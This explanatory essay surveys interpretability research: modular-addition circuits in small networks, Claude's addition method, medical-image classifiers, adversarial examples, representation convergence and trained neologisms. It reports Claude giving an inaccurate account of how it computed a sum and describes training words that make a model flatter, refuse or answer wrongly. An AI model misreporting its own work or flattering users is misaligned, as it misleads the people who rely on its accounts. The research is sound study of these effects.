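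People supplied the network's design, the training procedure and nearly 4,000 sums with their answers, but not the circle or the identities. The mathematics is centuries old, but its use here was unexpected, since a programmer would simply add the numbers and take the remainder. Researchers had to decode the network to find the method, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can learn it in an afternoon.

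### Testing the explanation

A formula can fit a network's output without describing how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues checked theirs in several ways. A weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When they replaced the scores with this sum, the error on unseen pairs fell.

They also removed frequencies from the output. Removing any one of the five made the error much larger, while removing any of the others did no harm. Keeping only the five reduced the error by 70 per cent. These interventions show that the network uses the frequencies, which a successful probe would not show. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeated both tests with a modulus of 31, and again the networks relied on a small set of frequencies.

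Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the cosine method grew steadily, although the error on unseen sums hardly changed. The network then shed its memorised answers, and its performance on unseen sums suddenly improved, even though the method behind the improvement had formed gradually.

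The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. This favours solutions with small weights, and the cosine method needs smaller weights than a memorised table does. Engineers chose this rule, and these networks never generalised without it or something similar. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation of grokking, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example.

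*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the network settled on those five frequencies, though its mathematical account is for a simpler two-layer network. Each neuron (a single unit in a layer) starts with random weights that contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the layers grows fastest, until the neuron responds to that one alone. On this account, a neuron's final frequency depends largely on chance, through its starting weights. Single neurons give noisy answers, but the noise cancels out across many neurons.

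### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks could solve the same problem differently. They called the method described above the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it then finds the midpoint between the points for the two numbers being added.

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling this gives 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The numbers 3 and 11 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies at 30 degrees, which doubles to 60 as well. The two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it. Every sum has its own line, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is closest to, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

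This method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint between 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the two sums are different. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which has no exact opposites, but numbers that are nearly opposite cause a similar problem. Their pizza network reduced the errors by using several circles with different frequencies. With only one circle it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

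The design of the network influences which method it learns. The clock method requires multiplying values from the two numbers, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that controls how much information each token takes from the others. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which the network's other layers can easily produce. Networks tended to learn the pizza method when the researchers held attention constant and the clock method when they let it vary fully.

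These results also show that a test can easily confirm a method that is only nearly right. In the pizza network, the clock formula still accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 99 per cent for the pizza formula. Removing the main frequencies would damage either kind of network, so that test can't distinguish them. A better test is to check whether the right answer's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It does in a pizza network, because the midpoint of two distant numbers is near the centre of the circle.

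Many of the networks seemed to use neither the clock nor the pizza method. Among transformers that got every sum right, only 34 per cent of those with one layer passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left the other methods for later study.

More recently, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one strategy, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number on a 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and by 4, it can only be 2. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of close candidates, and only the right answer scores well in every group. The number of frequencies needed grows with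 the logarithm of the modulus, so a much larger table needs only a few more.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, some of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found nearly the same shape, a filled disc, in the first-layer neurons of a clock and a pizza, and they conclude that the pure clock does not arise naturally in practice. But *Grokking Can Be Steered* applied the distance test to its own networks and classified them all as clocks. They scored at least 0.976, compared with 0.85 for the original clock and 0.17 for the original pizza. Both findings could be right, since one is about an early layer and the other is about the final output of different networks. Specialists agree about the circles and the frequencies, but they have not settled every detail of how these tiny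 networks add.

The method also appears in a network that works with pictures of numbers instead of symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports both grokking and the trigonometric identities in an image generator that had to take two pictures representing numbers and produce the picture representing their sum.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

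A commercial language model learns arithmetic from text, along with everything else. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "36+59=". They built an approximate copy of the model out of features that people can often interpret, and followed how these features affected one another. They checked such explanations by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

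Claude added 36 and 59 by two paths at once. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The model had memorised, as most people have, that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, but it did not carry a 1 as people do in the column addition taught at school.

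The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that has little to do with arithmetic exercises. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature and has learned something more general than a list of sums.

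### A wrong account of its own method

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They also traced how Claude computed 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. So the model had not switched to the schoolbook method, and its description was wrong.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's explanation differs from its method because it learned the two separately and nothing forced them to match. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating written explanations in which people carry the 1. But it had to learn to add "in its head", without writing out any steps, and no text described how to do that. There is no sign that the model had the true explanation available and was hiding it.

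A single sum can't show that models never have access to their own workings. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model has real access only if its description is accurate and depends on the internal state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may be repeating something from its training. Claude's account of its addition is inaccurate, as models' reports about themselves often are.

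Some self-reports are more accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which two models said how heavily they had weighed different factors in making choices. Their reports correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even in subject areas the training had not covered. But the models were reporting stable preferences, which is quite different from tracing the steps of one calculation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that faithful reports appeared much later in training than good decisions, and appeared suddenly, rather like grokking.

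For now, a model's explanation of how it did something is weak evidence of how it did it. But a model's failure to describe its method doesn't mean the method can't be explained. Claude's method can be explained in a few sentences, though people had to look inside the model to find it.

### How far decoding has scaled

Finding such methods takes a lot of human work. Nanda and colleagues report "significant amounts of manual effort" for a network with one layer and one task. For Claude, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from the successes. Anthropic estimated that even prompts of tens of words took a few hours of human work each, and that work still captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

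A more recent study shows that researchers can now recover a detailed method from a larger model, and that a small model can be a misleading guide to how a larger one works. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes how Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, finds the month six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Its activations arrange the months in a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by moving round that circle. For the addition it uses other circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers and so suit decimal arithmetic. A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer, helps with this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

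To test this, the researchers copied activations from questions about months into plain addition problems. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the model gave the sum they had predicted, such as 14, or that number plus 100. The method also helped explain the model's mistakes. The model answered 82 per cent of month questions correctly when the interval was no longer than a year, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. Even when it got a question wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the copied activations often produced the right sum, in this case 30, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

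*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general mechanism like this is a reason to trust the model on new examples, as long as it keeps using the mechanism. That seems right for the addition, but the month errors show that a sound mechanism can still pass its result to an unreliable one. The decoding is also incomplete. Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal to steer the model's answers through these circles, which suggests that other parts of the model also affect the result.

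In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Researchers have gone from studying small models that do arithmetic to extracting features from models with billions of weights, but nobody has decoded a whole model of that size as Nanda and colleagues decoded theirs. Automating the analysis is now one of the field's main directions, partly because there is far too much for people to do by hand.

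People can understand all the methods that researchers have decoded so far. This is some evidence against the idea that networks think in ways people cannot understand, but the sample is biased, because a method that people could not follow would also be very hard to decode. Such a method would probably be used on the prompts that gave no satisfying insight, or in the networks that were neither clocks nor pizzas.

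## Image classifiers that use patterns people do not see

Since decoding tends to miss methods that people couldn't follow, another approach is to start with tasks that people cannot do. If a network can predict something from a photograph that no expert can, it must be using a pattern the experts don't see, even if nobody has identified it yet. The best-known examples come from medical images.

### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

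A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye, including the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels that branch out from it, and the macula, which gives the sharpest vision. Ophthalmologists examine these photographs for signs of disease. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google presented a network that could tell a patient's sex from them, which ophthalmologists don't learn to do.

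Researchers usually measure such networks by their AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man's eye a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's eye. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. Poplin's network, trained on nearly 1.8 million images, scored 0.97.

Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had replicated this result. Korot and colleagues have since come close, with an AUC of 0.93 from about 174,000 images. But the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that their network's accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 per cent on photographs from another source. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, reached an AUC of only 0.80 with a mixed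 group of clinic patients. In a comparison by Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, networks trained on a few thousand images or fewer scored between 0.60 and 0.75. So networks do have this ability, but how well they perform depends heavily on the photographs. This would make sense if men's and women's retinas differ in many small ways that take many examples to learn.

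### Teaching people to see the difference

Poplin and colleagues also mapped the parts of each image that most affected the network's answer. The maps highlighted the optic disc in 78 per cent of the samples and the blood vessels in 71 per cent. A map like this shows where the useful information is, but not whether the network responds to the size, colour or shape of what is there.

In the earlier study *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues treated such maps only as a source of ideas to test. They trained their own network, which scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. Software then altered some photographs step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained a sharper optic disc and thick tubes that looked like blood vessels.

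From these pictures, the researchers wrote down 14 hypotheses, such as that the area around the optic disc is darker in men. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and the nine that held up on another 400, where five held up again. Men's eyes had a greater total vessel length, more branching points, more branches, more vessel coverage in the upper quadrant nearest the temple, and a darker area around the disc. The first three probably overlap, since a longer network of vessels usually has more branches.

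The researchers then tried to teach these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a man's eye and a woman's, and had to choose the man's. The ophthalmologists got 51.6 per cent right and the others 52.0 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. On a second test, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9 per cent and the others 66.2 per cent.

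The AUC is the probability of correctly telling a man's eye from a woman's in a random pair, so these scores correspond to an AUC of about 0.66. After a quarter of an hour, people had come close to the score of the network that inspired the lesson, but not to Poplin's 0.97. Some of the improvement may have come from the practice pairs rather than the five named differences, because no group practised without the presentation. The five differences describe the eyes, and the network may not have used them. To check, researchers would have to change one of them in a photograph, for example by lightening the area around the disc, and see whether the network's answer changed.

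*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a combination of measurements eye doctors already use distinguished young men from young women with an AUC of 0.78. Women's retinas were brighter in green and blue, their optic discs were more oval, and one artery ran closer to the centre of vision. Delavari and colleagues object that this research tested about 40 measurements on one set of images without correcting for chance findings. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women's retinas are also thinner at the macula, even after allowing for the length of the eye. This may help explain why Munk and colleagues' networks did better with three-dimensional scans (0.90) than with photographs.

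All this explains a good part of the signal, but not the gap between 0.78 and 0.97. In Delavari and colleagues' 2025 study of patients with diabetic eye disease, the maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, whereas in healthy eyes they had highlighted similar areas in both sexes. The researchers say the specific features behind this "remain unclear".

### Recorded race in X-rays

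*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race could do so from X-rays, which radiologists generally believed nobody could do. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one. For Black patients, the networks' AUC on chest X-rays was between 0.94 and 0.99, and it was 0.96 or above when the researchers tested networks on X-rays from other hospitals' collections. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (AUC of 0.87 to 0.96 for whole scans) and mammograms (0.81).

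The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. If the networks were detecting body weight, for example, body weight alone should predict race almost as well as the image does. None of the factors they tested predicted race nearly that well.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Diagnosed diseases | 0.57 to 0.61 |
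| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

Bone density did not explain the result either, because the AUC was still 0.94 to 0.96 when the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays, where dense bone shows up. Patients with no visible disease were as easy to classify as the rest. However, a network trained on a collection with equal rates of disease across groups reached an AUC of only 0.75.

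Damaging the images often had little effect. The networks' AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or larger, and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. It was 0.74 to 0.80 with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blurring. Given only a ninth of the image, the networks usually scored almost as well as with the whole image. When the researchers filtered out the broad areas of light and dark, leaving only fine texture, the networks still did well on images so degraded that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

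Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature responsible for the result. They acknowledged that a combination of factors might explain part of it, and they tested only a few combinations. They also assumed that, for two of their collections, hospitals had taken X-rays the same way regardless of the patient's race.

### What later studies found in the X-rays

That assumption now looks doubtful. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found that the way staff take an X-ray affects how well a network can predict race. One major factor is the view, the direction from which the X-rays pass through the body. Hospitals often use a different view for patients who are too ill to stand, so the view can carry information about a patient's health and care.

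Another part of the signal is just the number of pixels of each shade of grey. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a study by Burns and colleagues in which a model could identify race from this count, called a histogram. Shuffling all the pixels of an X-ray would leave its histogram unchanged, so this signal does not depend on any shape in the image. That fits with the success of networks on small patches.

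In heart scans, much of the information that networks used to predict race was outside the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks still predicted race accurately after researchers removed the heart from the image, and did worse on images cropped tightly around it. Fat under the skin and flaws in the image affected their predictions most.

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a system that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. The researchers gave it X-rays that a network had confidently classified as belonging to White or Asian patients. Many of the differences it listed concerned medical devices, such as the position of breathing tubes, or how often the lungs looked normal. The researchers conclude that such networks rely largely on non-biological factors. But the system's first answer matched the radiologists'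 description in only 47 per cent of benchmark cases, and the differences it finds accompany a network's decisions but may not cause them. Tubes also can't explain how networks succeed on images with no recognisable structure.

Researchers have identified several contributors, including the view, overall brightness, body fat and perhaps medical devices, but nobody has shown that together they account for the full AUC of 0.94 to 0.99. Sutariya and Petersen reduced the signal in networks trained to diagnose disease by cropping the images to the lungs. On an outside collection, the AUC for predicting race from the networks' activations fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the AUC for diagnosis hardly changed.

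A network that can detect such a signal doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) tested this for age and sex in six large medical models. Removing the directions for age and sex from a model's activations lowered its AUC for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, by up to 0.09. The model might have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased, or age and glaucoma might change the eye in similar ways. Sharma therefore compared diseased and healthy patients of about the same age, so that age no longer helped to predict the disease. Removing the same directions then did no measurable harm, which suggests that the models had been using age as a shortcut. They could still detect glaucoma in the matched patients, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had also learned something about the disease.

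### Changes too small to see

Ordinary photographs, like retinal images and X-rays, contain patterns that networks respond to but people do not see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In a typical case, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but the network classifies it as a cat.

A simple classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it takes images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. A positive total means "dog" and a negative total means "cat". A photograph of a dog scores 4. Someone then darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Nobody would notice a change of 1 per cent, but it lowers the total by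 0.001 for each pixel, or 10 for the whole image. The score falls to −6, so the classifier now labels the photograph "cat".

The same approach works on deep networks, though they are more complicated. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the pixels.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations in adversarial examples, which many researchers regarded as a malfunction, often contain real information about the categories. They designed an experiment to show it.

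The researchers trained a network on a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, including cats, dogs, frogs and ships. For each training photograph, they chose a category at random, altered the image imperceptibly until the network put it in that category, and changed the label to match. A photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat got the label "cat". To a person, the new collection would look like ordinary photographs with random labels, and there would seem to be nothing to learn from it.

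The researchers trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3 per cent right, where guessing would get 10 per cent. A network trained on the original collection got 95.3 per cent.

In a second version, each image was labelled with the next category on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned from these images what dogs look like to people would call every ordinary dog a frog. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, because they help to predict the category but a tiny change to the image can remove or reverse them.

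They also tried the opposite, removing non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on the result were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). One would expect this loss of accuracy if the faint patterns carry useful information.

### Objections to the experiment

The main objection is that some adversarial examples are bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes alterations that add or remove patterns found in the data from those that exploit a blind spot in a particular set of weights. Preetum Nakkiran made a similar point in 2019, in a response titled "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too". Nakkiran constructed altered images that fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs.

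Ilyas and colleagues replied that their argument requires only that some adversarial examples contain real features. That is a fair answer, because the new networks' scores on ordinary photographs would be very hard to explain otherwise. But it means that to show a network has found a pattern people have missed, researchers have to both fool the network and show that another network can learn something from the alteration.

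Another objection is that people can partly understand these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give them. For most of the images, they chose the computer's label more often than chance. So people have some insight into how networks classify such images, although picking the most likely label from a short list is much easier than spotting a faint pattern unaided.

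### The hypothesis that networks converge

These results suggest that networks represent the world very differently from people. Huh and colleagues proposed an opposing idea in 2024, that as networks improve, they all come to represent the world in the same way. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the things people see are imperfect copies of a deeper reality. On this view, photographs and sentences both come from the same world, so models that learn enough from either should represent it in similar ways.

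To test this, researchers can compare which things each model treats as similar. Suppose they give 1,000 photographs to an image model and the photographs' captions to a language model. For a photograph of a cat, the three nearest photographs in the image model's activations show a lynx, a dog and a fox. For its caption, the three nearest captions in the language model's activations describe a dog, a lynx and a mouse. Two of the three match, an overlap of 67 per cent, compared with about 0.3 per cent by chance. The researchers average the overlap over all the photographs and check whether larger or more capable models agree more.

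Huh and colleagues found that larger models represent data more similarly. But common ways of scoring similarity can make larger models look more alike than they are. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best score. Two 12-layer models offer 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models offer 2,304, so the larger pair has more chances to get a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), corrected for this by shuffling the data so that the items no longer matched and measuring how much agreement remained.

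After the correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size, but the overlap between neighbours kept rising. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that larger models agreed more on which items were close to each other, but not on how far apart the items were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best score across layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity. They consider overall convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus about what the models are converging towards. So far, only the weaker claim that models agree about neighbours is well supported.

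*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that models might agree partly because they have picked up the same accidental correlations. For example, if most photographs of cows have grass in them, many models may learn to associate cows with grass. The paper adds that even real agreement would not prove that the models had found a single underlying reality.

### Why machines can agree with each other and not with people

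Even if the hypothesis is right, capable networks need not end up with human concepts, although people live in the same world. An adversarial example, which is an image altered to fool one network, often fools others with different designs and training data, but not people. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the networks all having learned the same non-robust features. People don't use these features, although they are also part of the world, or at least part of how photographs record it.

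People and networks also learn from very different evidence. No ophthalmologist has studied 1.8 million retinal photographs labelled by sex, or had any reason to. Two networks trained on those photographs might well agree closely about a pattern that no doctor had noticed.

Agreement with people therefore has to be tested separately, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes one such test. If larger and better models are approaching a representation that human brains share, the changes that make models more like each other should also make them more like recordings of brain activity. Even a positive result would be an average over many words or images, so the models could still have particular features that people lack.

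### The difference between a cue and a concept

A pattern people do not see can be useful for prediction without being a concept. A hypothetical network might tell which of two hospitals took an X-ray, with 99 per cent accuracy, by adding up small clues from the lettering in the corner, the average brightness and the usual position of the tubes. These clues are connected only because they happen to occur together at one hospital. The pattern might stop working if that hospital bought a new machine, and knowing it would not help anyone understand X-rays or hospitals.

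A concept has more unity than a mere pattern. Chess positions that contain a fork look very different, but they share one idea: a single piece attacks two or more enemy pieces at once. A player who understands this idea can recognise a fork in a new position, set one up, or avoid one.

The race signal in X-rays looks more like the hospital example. People supplied the racial categories in the labels, and the networks found evidence for them. The evidence identified so far is a mixture of brightness, body fat and hospital practice, with no obvious single idea behind it. Some of the retinal differences are closer to concepts. For example, researchers can measure and explain the claim that men have longer retinal vessels, and test it in other groups of patients. Nobody had named this difference until someone looked for it, but people could learn to use it, as the grandmasters could with some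 of AlphaZero's ideas.

It is less clear whether non-robust features count as concepts. They seem to, because they help with a task and the relabelled photographs passed them from one network to another. But passing them on took a whole collection of images, and the experiment doesn't show whether the network learned a few coherent patterns or a very large number of unrelated ones. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* argues that the field needs a theory of artifacts to help separate patterns that belong to the things in a photograph from those that come from how people made or processed it.

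The experiment also has not shown that people cannot be taught to recognise these features. Software can calculate the exact alteration to any image and amplify it until people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues infer that people cannot understand the features from their brittleness, but brittleness is only a reason to expect difficulty. Delavari and colleagues' study suggests a more direct test, in which people would study the amplified patterns, practise with feedback, and then try to sort new images.

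## New words for what language models represent

People have no word for the faint pattern that makes a network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that language models also have concepts that people lack, and that people will need new words to understand them. This approach suits language models because a person can use a new word in a request and then ask the model what it means.

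### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. In their view, some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines, and even those that seem shared probably differ in detail. For example, in 2017 OpenAI reported that a single activation in a network tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The familiar name encourages people to assume that the activation matches the human idea of sentiment, and a new name would remind them to check.

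A useful word also leaves out the right amount of detail. A list of every calculation in AlphaZero would be exact but too long to think with. The remark that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is short but too vague to predict its moves. A word like "fork" falls in between. It also combines with other words, so players can talk about avoiding or threatening a fork.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any machine concept, but they point out that some descriptions would be long and cumbersome, as if people had no word for "house" and had to explain the idea every time. That is a good reason to coin words, but it supports a more modest claim than the paper's title makes, because a concept that people can describe at length lacks only a name. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that a name doesn't guarantee understanding, because learners have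 to be fairly close to an idea already, as the chess champions were to AlphaZero's.

Another objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples will probably persist and that superhuman systems will widen the gap. Both replies are reasonable, but neither measures how large the gap is now.

### Training a single word

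The proposed method changes only a tiny part of a language model. The model first represents each token as a list of numbers, which are weights. The method freezes all the existing weights and adds one new word with its own list, copied from an unrelated word.

Suppose the new word is "zorp" and the researchers want it to mean "in a single sentence". They take ordinary questions and add a request, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a zorp answer." They pair each request with a one-sentence reply and the long reply the model would normally give. Training then adjusts only the numbers for "zorp" to make the short reply more probable and the long one less probable. The model behaves exactly as before when a request doesn't contain "zorp".

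In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried this with seven concepts on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model with about 4 billion weights. They trained a word for each concept on 2,100 examples based on 700 questions, with replies written by a stronger model, and tested it on 100 other questions.

They also asked Gemma what each word meant. To check an answer, they replaced the word in a request with Gemma's description and measured whether the replies changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. It is a much better test than judging whether the description sounds right, since models can give convincing but false accounts of themselves, as Claude did when it described how it adds.

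The scores show how much of the gap between Gemma's usual replies and the example replies each method closed. Gemma's usual replies averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of that gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences. A score above 100 per cent means the replies went further than the examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First one-word synonym |
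|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short replies | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did surprisingly well, given that nobody had trained Gemma on descriptions of the words. Describing the word for wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such replies show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". But it had help from a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word into a single instruction. The researchers suspect that Gemini sometimes drew on the style of Gemma's answers as well as their content. For example, if Gemma's answers about the "like" word were themselves full of "like", Gemini could have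 used that to write the instruction.

### What a "lack" answer is

The best-known result came from an early, informal experiment with a word for one-sentence replies. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, its list included "lack". They thought this was a failure until they tried the word. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma replied "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same instruction cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4.

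Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has the same effect on a model. The effect is real, but the name makes it sound stranger than it is. Anyone who reads the tiramisu recipe can see what a "lack" answer is and could write one about pancakes. Gemma and Gemini are also both Google models, so they may have learned the association from similar training.

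Synonyms for the other six concepts had weaker effects. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25 per cent of the gap to flattery, and asking for a "nonfunctional" one closed 44 per cent of the gap to refusal. Some synonyms probably reflect the existing word whose numbers the researchers copied as a starting point for the new one. The new word for short replies began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The new word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5 per cent of the gap.

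People chose all seven concepts, and most of them already have ordinary names. The experiments therefore show that people can teach a model a word and that the model can often explain it, but not that it has concepts people lack. Two other experiments come closer to discovering such concepts.

In the earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model score its own replies, and trained a new word on the difference between those it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for a recipe that was extremely good in this sense, the model wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to give a recipe. Gemma gave the two kinds of reply average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word captured only part of what determines its scores, and that part isn't hard for people to understand.

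The later paper includes a property that has no everyday name. A reply has this property if a Gemini model gives it a higher probability than a reference reply to the same question. Gemma produced such replies 67 per cent of the time when the request contained a word trained for this property, and 28 per cent of the time when it contained five examples instead. This shows that a new word can convey a property that is hard to convey by example. The researchers tested whether Gemma could follow the word, but not whether people could learn what the replies had in common. It is also not known when models can explain such words. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a later account of this work, suggests that they may explain them less well when the concept is less closely tied to particular words.

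### Splitting activations into features

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that nobody has chosen in advance. An autoencoder is a network trained to convert its input into a code and then rebuild the input from that code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code has a very large number of features, but only a few can be active at once.

The reason for allowing so many features is a hypothesis called superposition. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises it, a language model represents more features than a layer has activations, so the features have to overlap. Each activation then takes part in many features, so looking at activations one at a time reveals little.

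Suppose a layer has just two activations, and for some word they are 3 and 4. The autoencoder has three features, each with its own direction: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild (3, 4) exactly as 3 of A plus 4 of B, or as 5 of C. Training minimises

squared reconstruction error + penalty × total strength of the active features

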